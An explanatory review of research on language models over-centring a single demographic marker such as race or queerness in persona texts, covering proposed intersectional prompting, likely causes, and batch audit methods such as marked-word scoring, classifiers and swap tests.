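# Intersectional prompting and post-generation audits against demographic over-centring in language model outputs

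## What is demographic over-centring, and what remedy has been proposed?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words come next, which it has learned to do from a very large body of writing. People steer it with a prompt, a written question or instruction. A persona prompt is an instruction to write as, or about, an invented person (a persona), such as a 60-year-old nurse or a gay man. Demographic over-centring is a fault in the resulting texts, in which a single fact such as the person's race, gender or disability dominates the whole portrait.

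In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) print a pair of such texts by Google's Gemma 3, both answering a question about plans for the upcoming holidays. Playing a cis man (a man who is not transgender), the model wrote about ageing parents and a small gathering with siblings. Playing a gay man, it wrote about relatives who try to understand him and fail, and about an aunt who asked at Christmas dinner whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". In a similar pair from the first version of the study, about where the person works, a "man" talked about the job and a "queer man" talked about how inclusive the workplace was. Any one of these answers is hard to object to, and many gay men do have relatives like that aunt. Ghosal and colleagues wanted to know whether gay personas talk about other things as often as other personas do.

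That first version, from July 2025, looked for harmful representation (portrayals that stereotype or do damage), narrow representation and discursive othering. Representation is narrow when one group appears in only a few kinds of story while other people are shown in the full range of human experience. Discursive othering occurs when talk about a member of a group keeps returning to the group's identity and its troubles, even where identity is irrelevant. Ghosal and colleagues tested six models that anyone can download, in five settings: housing, medical appointments, casual conversation, letters of recommendation and the workplace.

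The words "respect", "diverse", "inclusive" and "fair" appeared about 5 to 31 times as often in the queer versions, depending on the model. A simulated landlord asked a man about lease terms and parking, but began with a short speech about welcoming diversity when meeting a trans man. A supervisor giving a genderqueer woman a poor performance review stopped to check her pronouns. In all six models, the difference in topics in housing, casual conversation and work was also wider when the model spoke as the queer person than when it spoke to one.

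A later version of the study covers four models, two of them newer than any in the first version. It makes a cleaner comparison by using prompts that name a queer identity, an explicitly non-queer one ("straight woman") or a bare one ("woman"), so that Ghosal and colleagues could check whether stating any identity has the same effect. They generated 100 texts per prompt, deleted the identity terms and ran three tests. A simple classifier that looks only at which words occur recovered the queer texts more reliably than the others in every combination of model and setting except two (medical conversations from Meta's Llama 3.3 and recommendation letters from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5). The mix of topics differed significantly between the identity groups for every model and setting. In the third test, LGBTQ+ readers guessed the identity behind 204 texts each from Gemma and Llama. From these guesses,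 Ghosal and colleagues estimate that 38% of Gemma's queer texts and 74% of Llama's still carried a signal that readers almost always recognised.

The 38% figure leaves 62% of Gemma's queer texts with no signal that readers could detect. The study found a tilt across thousands of texts, but many individual texts are free of it.

Queer people do meet more discrimination at work and more conflict at home, so the models may only be reflecting real differences in people's lives. Ghosal and colleagues accept that these differences exist, but argue that a neutral question should still draw a similar spread of topics from everyone. They add that the recommendation letters shared many topics across all the groups, which shows that a model can be given an identity without focusing on it. The second argument is stronger, because the first assumes what real people would say and the study has no human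 baseline, meaning the same measurement taken on text or answers from real people of the group. The study compares models' queer texts only with their other texts, so it can establish a difference but not how much of that difference is excessive.

### What persona prompts ask for

Personas come from product design, where they are fictitious users, based on data about real ones, that give a team someone specific to design for. Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025), in *Using AI for User Representation*, found that researchers also generate personas to train counsellors, represent an online creator's audience and develop characters for stories. Developers use them to give chatbots a character and to produce extra training data for other models. Social scientists use them to simulate survey respondents and experimental subjects, which is far cheaper than recruiting people. *Veracity labels flip the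 emotional tone of language models* (2026) summarises research on this last use. Early studies found that models could approximate the answers of demographic groups, but later ones warned of homogenisation, which means making members of a group seem more alike than they are.

Salminen and colleagues also looked at what the prompts contain. They started with 52 articles on generated personas and collected 83 prompts from the 27 that disclosed them. The prompts mention 150 pieces of information that a persona should have, of which 78 (52%) are demographic. Interests appear five times, hobbies three times, goals twice, and the number of friends once.

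Those figures explain a good deal about why the issue arises in practice, but they need careful reading. Salminen and colleagues count names and occupations as demographics, and these make up 23 of the 78 demographic attributes. Race and ethnicity together appear only three times. Age, gender, race, ethnicity and religion account for 31 of all 150 attributes, about a fifth. The prompts therefore seldom specify race, and they give little detail of any kind. An article's prompts named 5.5 attributes on average, against 8.8 in an earlier review of personas built from data by older methods, and 11 of the 27 articles set a length limit, in one case 30 words. A model given only an age, a job and a gender has little else to build a short description on. The figures do not show whether it then relies on those facts, and Salminen and colleagues say they have no evidence on how prompt design affects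 the resulting persona.

### Over-centring and its neighbours

An identity marker is a word or detail that signals membership of a demographic group. Over-centring means giving one identity marker more weight in a text than the prompt, the task or real people's own accounts warrant. For example, an answer full of references to blindness is right if the prompt asks a blind man what it is like to cross a busy road, but odd if it asks him to recommend a novel.

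Demographic over-centring is easy to identify in programming problems, because nobody's identity bears on the solution. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports that when prompts included demographic cues about the user, some answers mentioned those cues, more often on easy problems than on hard ones. References to nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in the final answers than in the reasoning the models wrote beforehand, so checking only the final answers would miss some of the cues' effect.

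Over-centring is a different fault from open hostility. Ostrow and Lopez, in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, used survey questions about how society perceives various groups, which elicited more negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities. Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, in *QueerGen*, scored sentence completions for sentiment, toxicity and regard, which is roughly how well a text treats the person it describes. A warm paragraph about nothing except a woman's queerness could do well on all three. *QueerGen*'s fourth measure, the diversity of the completions, is more relevant to over-centring.

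A text can also be over-centred when it is consistent with every fact in the prompt but makes little use of most of them. This differs from the error in an experiment that *Veracity labels* describes, where models failed to follow the prompt and replaced the opinion it had assigned to a persona with the one stereotypically associated with the persona's group.

A third problem, in a way the reverse of over-centring, is that models leave groups out. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), the populations that models generated were predominantly young, educated and from rich Western democracies. A developer could correct this by requesting more minority personas, but each of those could then be over-centred.

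Over-centring is easiest to miss in flattering text. Lai (2026), in *Safe but scripted*, had four leading models write 120 everyday romance stories about couples of two men, two women, or a man and a woman. An audit for overt bias found none. But the models repeatedly wrote about emotional refuge for female couples and building a future for male couples, while mixed couples got the traditional default. Lai calls this "benevolent stereotyping". *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) reported a similar pattern after comparing ten AI-written design personas with ten by human authors. Readers found the AI-written ones clearer and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical.

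Race shows the same pattern. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2025) compared generated personas with self-descriptions by real Americans. One of their analyses looked for marked words, which are significantly more frequent in texts about one group than in texts about a reference group treated as the default (here, white personas). For the minority groups these included "resilience", "heritage" and "wisdom", all of them compliments. Penn State's report on the study, *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, gives the example of a 50-year-old African American woman whose persona brought up gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. The real participants mostly talked about work, parenting, volunteering and their health, though a real woman might well mention one or two of the persona's topics. Narayanan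 Venkit and colleagues call the fault "benevolent bias", and a filter that looks for insults would miss it.

### The two-part proposal

The proposed remedy comes from the first version of that paper, which appeared in May 2025 and closes with six recommendations. The first is to make persona prompts "intersectional" and "contextualized" by including hobbies, "relational dynamics" and personal goals as well as demographic facts, and then to check whether the generated texts still "disproportionately center any single identity marker, especially race" despite the broader background in the prompt.

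The first part calls for individuating details, which are facts about one person other than demographic categories, such as a hobby, a friendship or a goal. The second part calls for a post-generation audit, which checks finished outputs, singly or in bulk, for over-centring. The recommendation gives little detail about how to do this. It sets no threshold for "disproportionately" and does not specify what should happen to a text that fails. Other recommendations on the list help a little by suggesting that outputs be compared with real self-descriptions and that members of the groups portrayed be involved in the checking.

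Researchers use "intersectional" in two senses. The older sense refers to combined categories, and reflects the idea that being a Black woman is not just being Black plus being a woman, so a study should look at the combination directly. A prompt in this sense might read, "You are a 34-year-old Black woman. Describe your average day." The proposal needs the second sense, in which the prompt keeps the demographic facts and adds individuating details: "You are a 34-year-old Black woman. You repair old radios, you share a flat with your brother, and you are saving to open a workshop. Describe your average day." From here on, "intersectional prompting" means using a persona prompt that combines several demographic facts with individuating details.

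The distinction matters for reading the evidence because the first prompt adds identity markers with nothing to balance them, while the second gives the model something else to write about. An experiment on combined categories could find that they make stereotyping worse or better, but neither result would be much evidence about the effect of adding the radios. The older sense also exposes a gap in the proposed audit. A check for "any single identity marker" could pass a text built entirely around being a Black woman, because neither race nor gender alone may dominate it.

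Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did not test the proposal. They varied the amount of detail in their prompts, but even the most detailed gave only race, age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. No prompt mentioned a hobby, a friend or an ambition, so the case for adding them is an inference from what went wrong without them. There is some evidence that audits can detect over-centring, because the study itself audited finished texts and found it. However, the researchers did not then reject or rewrite those texts and measure again.

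Narayanan Venkit and colleagues wrote that their recommendations do not guarantee ethical or trustworthy personas. When they published the final version in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026, they had moved the recommendations from the printed paper to an online appendix. The main text keeps a general call for stricter auditing and for validation by the communities portrayed, but omits the hobbies and personal goals.

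## Why do language models build a person around one identity marker?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that models learn about many groups from what outsiders write, that training favours typical answers over varied ones, and that a prompt which names an identity already treats it as important. A simpler explanation, used to support adding hobbies and goals to persona prompts, is that a model given only a woman's age and race has little else to write about. Adding these details might make the identity seem less important, but it would not change what the model learned in training.

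Wang and colleagues' experiment compared models with people. They recruited 3,200 participants in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants represented 16 identities: Black, White and Asian people; women, men and non-binary people; Black women, Black men, White women and White men as combined categories; three generations; and people with ADD or ADHD, with impaired vision, or with no disability. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a small version of Meta's Llama 2, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose makers had removed moralising answers from its training examples. The researchers ran all four in July and August 2023, so the results apply to models that are now several generations old.

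The nine questions required written answers, so the study is more relevant to personas than the many experiments that use multiple choice. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two asked for political opinions, on subjects where a national election survey had shown the closest link between identity and opinion. Three asked for a subjective judgement, such as whether a message was toxic. The other three imitated tasks like product research, in which a developer might use personas only to collect a wider range of answers. For most of the analysis, Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers from each model for each identity and question.

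### Writing about a group and writing by its members

Most text on the internet does not state whether its author is Asian or blind. Text that uses a phrase like "the Asian person" is more likely to be about that person than by them, and its author may well not be Asian. A model that learns which words tend to follow "blind person" therefore learns, in part, what sighted people write about blindness.

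If this explanation is right, a model's answers should resemble an outsider's guess more than a member's own account. Wang and colleagues collected answers from some participants responding as themselves and from others responding as they imagined a member of a different group would. They deleted explicit identity words and measured similarity in six ways. Two measures compared words and short phrases, two compared embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together), and two compared the answers after converting them to a five-point scale.

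Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for the question about life in America. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 16 of the 24 when they spoke as a non-binary person, and in 18 when they spoke as a person with impaired vision. Across the two political questions, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 of 48 for people with impaired vision. One answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, began by regretting that the speaker could not "visually observe the nuances" of the Mexican border, although most sighted Americans have also formed their views on immigration without observing it.

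These counts measure how consistently the models leaned towards the outsiders, but not how far. The comparisons also overlap because all six measures use the same answers, so 18 out of 24 is much weaker evidence than 18 successes in 24 separate experiments would be.

On the question about life in America, White people had the most lopsided result, with model answers closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race, which they tend to see as the norm, so explicit mentions of whiteness come disproportionately from others. This result is good evidence for the training-text explanation, because we would not expect it if models simply absorbed prejudice against minorities. On the political questions, the figure fell to 15 of 48 for White people, compared with 26 for women and 27 for Generation Z. The toxicity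 questions and similar tasks showed no such effect, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

Wang and colleagues did not change any model's training text, so they infer the cause from the pattern of results. They also measured how closely the models' answers resemble those of outsiders, which is not quite the same as over-centring, since none of the six measures records how much of an answer is about identity. The border example suggests how the two are connected. A sighted person speaking for a blind stranger knows only that the stranger is blind, and is likely to use that fact. Wang and colleagues compare this with disability research that blindfolded sighted people instead of asking blind people to take part.

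Wang and colleagues also tested whether names work better than identity labels. An author's name often appears beside the author's own writing, whereas a label such as "Black man" rarely does. If it matters who wrote the training text, then "Darnell Pierre" should produce answers closer to those of real Black men than the label does. The researchers tried two names for each of the four combinations of race and gender. For Black men and Black women, names often moved the answers part of the way towards members' own accounts, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama 2. Names for White people helped less. Later experiments have combined names with interview formats. Names cannot help with every identity, though, because they don't show whether someone is blind or non-binary, two of the groups that the models most consistently misportrayed.

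### Why the answers are so alike

An outsider's guess does more damage when a model repeats it across many answers. Wang and colleagues found that all four models gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and by nearly all of the four measures of diversity. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. When prompted to answer as non-binary people, the models often produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants gave more complicated accounts, including one from a transmasculine person who uses both "he" and "they".

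Wang and colleagues attribute this to how models are trained. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training penalises it by the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. They argue that training this way rewards more likely text and so erases differences within a group.

That argument is mathematically incomplete. Suppose 60% of women's accounts of their evenings turn to family and 40% to something else. A model that gives family a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. A model that gives it a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.98, because its loss is large each time a woman writes about something else. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. A perfect predictor would therefore reproduce the variety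 in its training text, at least if it picks words in proportion to their probabilities.

So the sameness must have another source too. Real models predict imperfectly, and may have been trained on too little text by groups such as blind teenagers to distinguish them from other blind people. Developers also train models further to give answers that users and companies prefer, which can make those answers less varied. Wang and colleagues suspect that this later training made the two GPT models especially uniform. But Wizard Vicuna Uncensored's answers were also less varied than people's, which suggests that training a model to be inoffensive doesn't fully explain the sameness.

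An obvious response is to make the model less predictable by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. The program raises each word's probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, but at 1.4, a choice between two words at 90% and 10% becomes roughly 83% and 17%.

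Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, using the combined categories of race and gender. At 1.4 the model began to write nonsense, which was the only reason it used more unusual phrases than people did. On the other three measures, its responses were still less varied than people's. A higher temperature makes all unlikely words more common, not just the ones that lead to an unusual but believable life. The proposal is therefore to write some details of such a life into the prompt.

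### What a prompt implies by naming an identity

People usually mention things because they matter. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker's remarks are relevant. Similarly, a story that introduces its narrator as blind will usually make the blindness important to what follows. A model trained on such writing could be expected to continue a persona prompt the same way, even if the prompt's writer mentioned blindness only for completeness.

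Wang and colleagues also object that identity prompts build in the assumption that identity makes a difference. They call the result essentialisation, meaning that a group's characteristics come to look fixed and innate. In one of their product-research questions, they asked models to comment on a friend's post about moving to another planet, a subject with no obvious connection to race or gender. GPT-4's answers as a Black woman included "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis", while its answers as a White man included "Hey buddy". Llama 2 began most of its answers as a Black woman with "Oh, girl".

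A similar tendency appears in simulated surveys. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) swapped the demographic facts in simulated respondents' profiles and found that each fact affected the models' answers, including in ways that human data do not support.

Those reactions do not prove that the prompt's implied emphasis is the cause. If the training text is full of outsiders' caricatures of a group, a model could give the same answers without treating the prompt as a sign that the identity matters. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to keep the identity in the prompt and change only how important it seems.

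Wang and colleagues' third alternative comes closer to the proposed remedy but does not test it. They asked whether a developer who only wants a wide range of answers needs demographic personas. In place of race, gender, age or disability, they tried political leanings, astrological signs, Myers-Briggs personality types and crowdworker-written personas of at least five sentences, including one of someone who liked chicken and rice and had a cat named George. They also tried giving no persona. They collected 99 answers for each condition, but compared the range of answers only between prompts, not with the range people give.

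Every model could give its widest range of answers without demographic personas. The crowdworkers' personas generally produced the most variety, although astrology and personality types also worked well with Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, and prompts without a persona usually produced the least. So ordinary personal facts can make a model's output more varied. But these personas replaced the demographic labels, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a prompt combines the two, for example by describing a Black woman who has a cat named George.

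One measure of range was high for the crowdworkers' personas because GPT-4 often worked extra details about the persona into its answers. If a model treats everything in a prompt as something to mention, adding a hobby may make race less prominent, but it may also produce a woman who brings up her radios when someone asks about therapy. The portrait would then not be much more lifelike.

### Do newer models still do it?

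Wang and colleagues expected these problems to last as long as developers train models to predict online text, and made no claim about models trained in other ways. Research from the second half of 2026 mostly supports this prediction, although it concerns survey answers more than written portraits.

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published an experiment on whether its polls could be reproduced with "digital twins", simulated respondents each given a profile of personal information to stand in for a survey-taker. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic subgroups and to make some responses look nearly universal. These faults resemble the ones Wang and colleagues found in 2023, which were too much weight on the group and too little variety among the answers. Smith notes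 in the report's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), that errors were especially likely for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The surveys covered seven topics, including health, crime, technology and values, and the groups differed in sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Ratto found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models were also less accurate for disadvantaged groups, including people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities.

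Using information about groups can make a model's predictions less accurate than an average that ignores groups, if the model exaggerates how much the groups differ. Suppose that 45% of one group and 55% of another support a policy, for an average of 50%. Predicting 50% for both groups is wrong by five points each time. A model that predicts 30% and 70% correctly identifies which group is more supportive, but is wrong by 15 points each time.

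The comparison slightly favours the average, which comes from the same survey the models are trying to predict. A model could get every difference between groups right and still be less accurate than the average because all its guesses were ten points too high. But Ratto also found that models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, which a uniform error would not explain. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reached a similar result by a different method. A guess that ignored demographics matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 combinations of test settings. Much of the models' accuracy came from being close to the overall average, and they rarely recovered the real pattern of differences between groups.

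Findings differ on the direction of the error. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models make groups look more alike than they are. The models kept differences in people's circumstances but flattened or even reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto found that models compress differences on some topics and exaggerate them on others, and can erase real differences in access to services and in other lived experience. Models therefore don't always exaggerate identity, though the label still changes their answers, often by the wrong amount or on the wrong subject.

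These surveys cannot show whether newer models over-centre identity in prose, because a model might give a Black woman an average opinion on taxes and still fill her life story with gospel music. Better evidence on prose comes from Ghosal and colleagues, who studied newer models such as Gemma 3. Their findings make it hard to dismiss the problem as limited to models from 2023, but they do not show which of the three causes is responsible.

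### What psychology suggests about adding details

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people for decades. In *A Continuum of Impression Formation* (1990), Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg argue that we put people into a category, such as "old man" or "nurse", almost as soon as we meet them. If the person is of no particular interest to us, our judgement may stop there.

In this theory, if the person does matter to us, we pay attention to their other characteristics and check whether these fit the category. If they fit well enough, we keep our first impression. If they don't, we look for a better or narrower category, so that "old man" might become "retired boxer". We are likely to build an impression from the person's characteristics one at a time only when no category fits.

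Neuberg and Fiske had tested the claim about motivation in 1987. Their participants expected to work with a man who had been in hospital for schizophrenia. When their chance of a prize depended on how well he did, they paid more attention to information about him as an individual and relied less on the category. The other participants had the same information but less reason to use it.

Other experiments show that the kind of information matters. Anne Locksley and colleagues, in *Sex Stereotypes and Social Judgment* (1980), asked people to predict how assertive a man or woman would be. A single example of assertive or passive behaviour removed the effect of the person's sex on the prediction, but information unrelated to assertiveness left the stereotype in place. But in 1989, James Hilton and Steven Fein found that details which merely seemed relevant could also weaken a stereotype, while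 clearly irrelevant details did not.

Information about an individual can even increase stereotyping. In a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross, people who learned only that a girl called Hannah came from a rich or a poor background rated her ability at about her school grade. Others also watched her take a test, on which she got some hard questions right and some easy ones wrong. Those who thought she was rich rated her ability considerably higher than those who thought she was poor, because each group interpreted the same performance in line with what it expected.

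These findings give qualified support to the proposal when applied to persona prompts. A detail should help most when it specifies something the stereotype would otherwise fill in. If a model tends to make Black women religious, adding that one of them repairs radios may do little good, but adding that she spends her Sundays at the radio club may do more. The model could turn an ambiguous goal, such as wanting to "give something back", into another sign of her resilience.

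But there are reasons to doubt this analogy. In Fiske and Neuberg's theory, extra information helps because a perceiver who would have stopped at the category starts to pay attention. A language model processes the whole prompt regardless of how much the person matters. Many models have a component called "attention", but it calculates how much each word affects the processing of the others and isn't driven by a motive to be accurate. A new detail changes the output only through patterns the model has learned, which may combine the detail with the identity. For example, if a prompt says that a blind man likes cooking, the model could easily describe him finding his way around the kitchen by smell.

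The tasks also differ. Participants in the psychology experiments mostly rated a person on a few traits, using the information they were given. A model writing a life story has to make up nearly everything. If the prompt mentions only a woman's race, two hobbies and a brother, the model can still base her childhood, friends and politics on her race.

How much the details help should also depend on which cause contributes most to the problem. If models dwell on identity mainly because the prompt makes it seem important, adding other facts could help a great deal. If the main cause is outsiders' writing, the label will keep the same associations however many facts are added. If the main problem is that personas are too alike, details will make them differ mostly in ways the prompt writer has thought of.

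## How can an auditor tell that one marker has too much weight?

An auditor usually has only the prompts and the finished texts to work with. One generated persona of a Black woman who sings gospel in a church choir is not evidence of a fault. If 80 out of 100 such personas sing gospel, something has gone wrong, even though an auditor could reasonably pass each of the 80 on its own.

Judging a batch of texts and judging a single text are therefore separate tasks. In a batch, the auditor can count how often something comes up in texts about one group and compare that with texts about another, as most existing methods do. With a single text, the auditor has no frequencies to compare and can only check the text against its prompt. Someone who generates 10,000 survey respondents mainly needs the batch judged, while someone who trains counsellors with one simulated client needs that client judged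 individually.

### Finding marked words

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) introduced the marked-words method that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues later used. The study gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered all 15 combinations of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders, and each model wrote 90 texts per combination.

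The auditor first chooses a target, such as all the texts about Black people, and a reference group. Cheng and colleagues used White people as the reference for race and men as the reference for gender, because American writing often leaves both unstated. The auditor then tests whether each word's frequency differs significantly between the target texts and the reference texts.

That test is difficult because chance produces large differences between the counts of common words and large ratios between the counts of rare ones. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows both problems in a comparison of Democratic and Republican speeches about abortion in the US Senate. Ranking words by the difference in their share of each party's speech put very common words such as "the" and "to" at the top. Ranking them by odds ratio put "April" above "baby" and its variants, because Republicans'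 odds of using "April" were 7.4 times the Democrats', compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

Their solution was to adjust the ratio and then divide it by its own uncertainty. Say that a word occurs y₁ times among the n₁ words of the target texts, and y₂ times among the n₂ words of the reference texts. Monroe and colleagues add a prior to both sides, which works like a number of imaginary extra occurrences. If a is the number added for this word and A is the total added for all words, the smoothed log-odds ratio is

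δ = ln( (y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a) ) − ln( (y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a) )

and the word's score is approximately

z = δ / √( 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a) )

The square root is the standard error of δ. It is large when a word is rare, so a rare word needs a much bigger ratio to reach the same score.

Here are invented counts for two batches of 10,000 words each, or roughly 90 short texts. The prior adds 1,000 words in total, divided among words according to how common each is in general.

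| Word | Target count | Reference count | Prior (a) | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heritage | 30 | 10 | 2 | 0.98 | 2.90 |
| diaspora | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.43 | 1.07 |
| the | 560 | 500 | 50 | 0.11 | 1.86 |

For "heritage", δ is ln(32/10,968) − ln(12/10,988), or 0.98. The standard error is √(1/32 + 1/12), or 0.34. Dividing δ by the standard error gives a score of 2.90. Only "heritage" passes the usual threshold of 1.96, although "the" has the largest difference in counts and "diaspora" has the largest ratio (infinite without the prior). If a word were really equally frequent in both groups, chance would put its score above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

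The prior can come from several sources. Cheng and colleagues used the other texts in their dataset. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016), which compared language around male and female streamers, used a background collection of text. The paper argues that this lets the method find real differences in common words without overstating random fluctuations in rare ones.

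In GPT-4's personas, "heritage" was a marked word for Asian, Black and Latine people (Latine is a gender-neutral form of Latino). Since the same word marks three very different groups, the model seems to have been writing as much about having an ethnicity as about any particular one. The marked words for nonbinary people included "gender", "identity", "norms" and "expectations". Those for White people mostly described physical features, such as "blonde" and "freckles".

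The first word on the White list, though, was "white", and the first on the Asian list was "asian". A model told to be an Asian woman will naturally use the words "Asian" and "woman", which shows only that it followed the prompt. An auditor should therefore delete words copied from the prompt, along with close variants and pronouns, before looking for marked words. Otherwise these words fill the top of the list and can suggest that a model overemphasizes an identity it mentioned only once.

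Deleting repeated statements of identity removes evidence of over-centring. A model that begins every answer with "As a nonbinary person" is clearly over-centring that identity, so it makes sense to count these repetitions separately before deleting them.

The formula also treats every occurrence of a word as independent. In the example, the 30 uses of "heritage" could come from 30 texts that use it once or from five that use it six times each, and the score would be the same. In the second case, five texts are unusual and the other 85 may be fine. An auditor can easily tell these cases apart by also counting the texts that contain the word.

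### Other ways to examine a batch

An auditor can also delete the identity words and train a classifier to guess the group from the remaining text, as Ghosal and colleagues did. In *Marked Personas*, classifiers of this kind reached an accuracy of 0.96 on GPT-4's texts and 0.92 on GPT-3.5's. Some of that accuracy may be due to class imbalance, because each classifier separated one group from all the rest. With 15 groups of equal size, a classifier that always answers "not this group" is right 93% of the time.

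A more basic problem is that a classifier needs only one clue to identify the group. If every text about a Middle-Eastern woman mentions an abaya (a long, loose robe) and then has eleven sentences about fishing, the classifier can be right every time, though the texts are hardly over-centred. Monroe and colleagues objected to classifiers for a different reason. The auditor already knows which group each text is about and needs to find out how the group affects the choice of words.

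An auditor can also measure how much the texts about one group differ in meaning, usually by turning each text into an embedding and averaging the distance between all pairs. A low average is a sign of homogenisation, but it doesn't show what the texts have in common. A hundred personas who all run a coffee shop and love hiking would score low even if none mentioned race, while a hundred who each discuss a different aspect of being Black might score high. Diversity is therefore most useful alongside a measure of content, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculated it as one of several scores.

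A text can be recognisable as one group's without being a caricature. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) tried to measure recognisability and caricature separately in *CoMPosT*, which has the same lead author as *Marked Personas*. They asked GPT-4 for online forum posts by people of various ages, genders, races and political views, on topics from cars to abortion. For each persona and topic, they also collected two comparison batches. One prompt gave the topic but described the writer only as "a person", and the other gave the persona but no topic.

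The first measure, individuation, is how accurately a classifier distinguishes the persona's posts on a topic from posts by "a person" on the same topic. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the classifier cannot tell the two sets of posts apart, there is no caricature and the test stops.

The second measure, exaggeration, shows how far the persona has displaced the topic. It starts by using the marked-words method to find the words that distinguish the two comparison batches from each other. For a nonbinary person and guitar music, these might be "identity" and "inclusive" on one side and "chords" and "notes" on the other. Subtracting the average embedding of the topic words from that of the persona words gives a direction in the space of meanings, running from the topic towards the persona. Cheng and colleagues then calculated how closely each batch lines up with that direction,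 on a scale from −1 to 1, and combined the averages:

exaggeration = (persona with topic − topic only) / (persona only − topic only)

If the averages were, for example, 0.10 for the persona's posts on the topic, −0.10 for the topic alone and 0.30 for the persona alone, exaggeration would be 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the posts are as much about the topic as anyone's would be, and a score of 1 means they read as if there were no topic.

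Classifiers could distinguish every persona from "a person" at better than chance. In a second format, modelled on a survey interview, average individuation was above 0.95 for every persona, so it could not help compare them. Exaggeration was more informative, and in the forum posts it was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. When GPT-4 was asked to write as a nonbinary person about reading guitar music, it wrote about being accepted by the guitar community and included little about reading music.

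General topics produced more exaggeration than specific ones. Cheng and colleagues took "health", the highest-scoring topic, and made it more specific in five steps, ending with full questions such as what had most helped someone's mental health during a very dark period. Exaggeration fell as the topic became more specific. This is direct evidence that adding detail to a prompt can make a persona less of a caricature, but the added detail was about the topic, and the persona was still a bare label. They suggest richer personas only as future work.

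The test detects personas that crowd out the topic, so it misses stereotypes that appear only when there is nothing else to discuss. With no topic to write about, GPT-4's simulated women recommended things like a new vacuum cleaner that made cleaning easier, which the other personas did not, yet the woman persona's exaggeration scores were low. The test also requires a topic, so it cannot be applied directly to prompts like "Describe yourself". It is quick to run, though. *Shachi* (2025), a simulation toolkit that reproduced the test with GPT-3.5, reports a running time of about 20 minutes.

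An auditor can isolate the effect of one marker by changing it, keeping the rest of the prompt the same and comparing the outputs. Models give different answers to the same prompt, so each version needs many runs.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, built a large benchmark on this principle. They took existing tests of bias and inserted an extra marker, so that "a man and a woman" became "an Asian man and an Asian woman", with the story and the correct answer unchanged. Because any extra word might affect a model, they also tried adding "standing" in one task, where models had to pick the least biased of several options. Averaged over five models, "standing" lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) by 0.008, while "White" raised it by 0.025 and "Black" by 0.102. The two models from Alibaba's Qwen family responded no more strongly to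 "Black" than to "standing", so nearly all of the average effect of "Black" came from the other three.

Their results also show why an average isn't enough. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to recognise biased statements about gender, adding "Black" raised its F1 score from 0.47 to 0.64, but 34% of its originally correct answers became wrong, while 44% of its incorrect ones became right. Similarly, a swap could make half of a batch of personas more focused on race and the other half less so, leaving the average unchanged.

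A swap test that exchanges "Black" for "White" will not detect a model's excessive focus on race if the model dwells on race equally in both versions. Adding a third version without a racial label, as Ghosal and colleagues did, is a good safeguard. A swap test also cannot show how much effect the label should have.

### How far to trust a judge

Counting words and comparing embeddings both miss problems that a reader would notice at once. For example, a story might never mention race but make every event a test of the heroine's resilience. An auditor could ask people to read the texts, or save money by asking another language model.

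Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on whether model judges agree with people. GPT-5.2 rated passages by ten models for bias on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the researchers added "White", "Black", "male" or "female" to the prompts. This gave 40 changes in average score. Human raters scored a sample of the passages and agreed with GPT-5.2 on the direction of 35 of the 40 changes.

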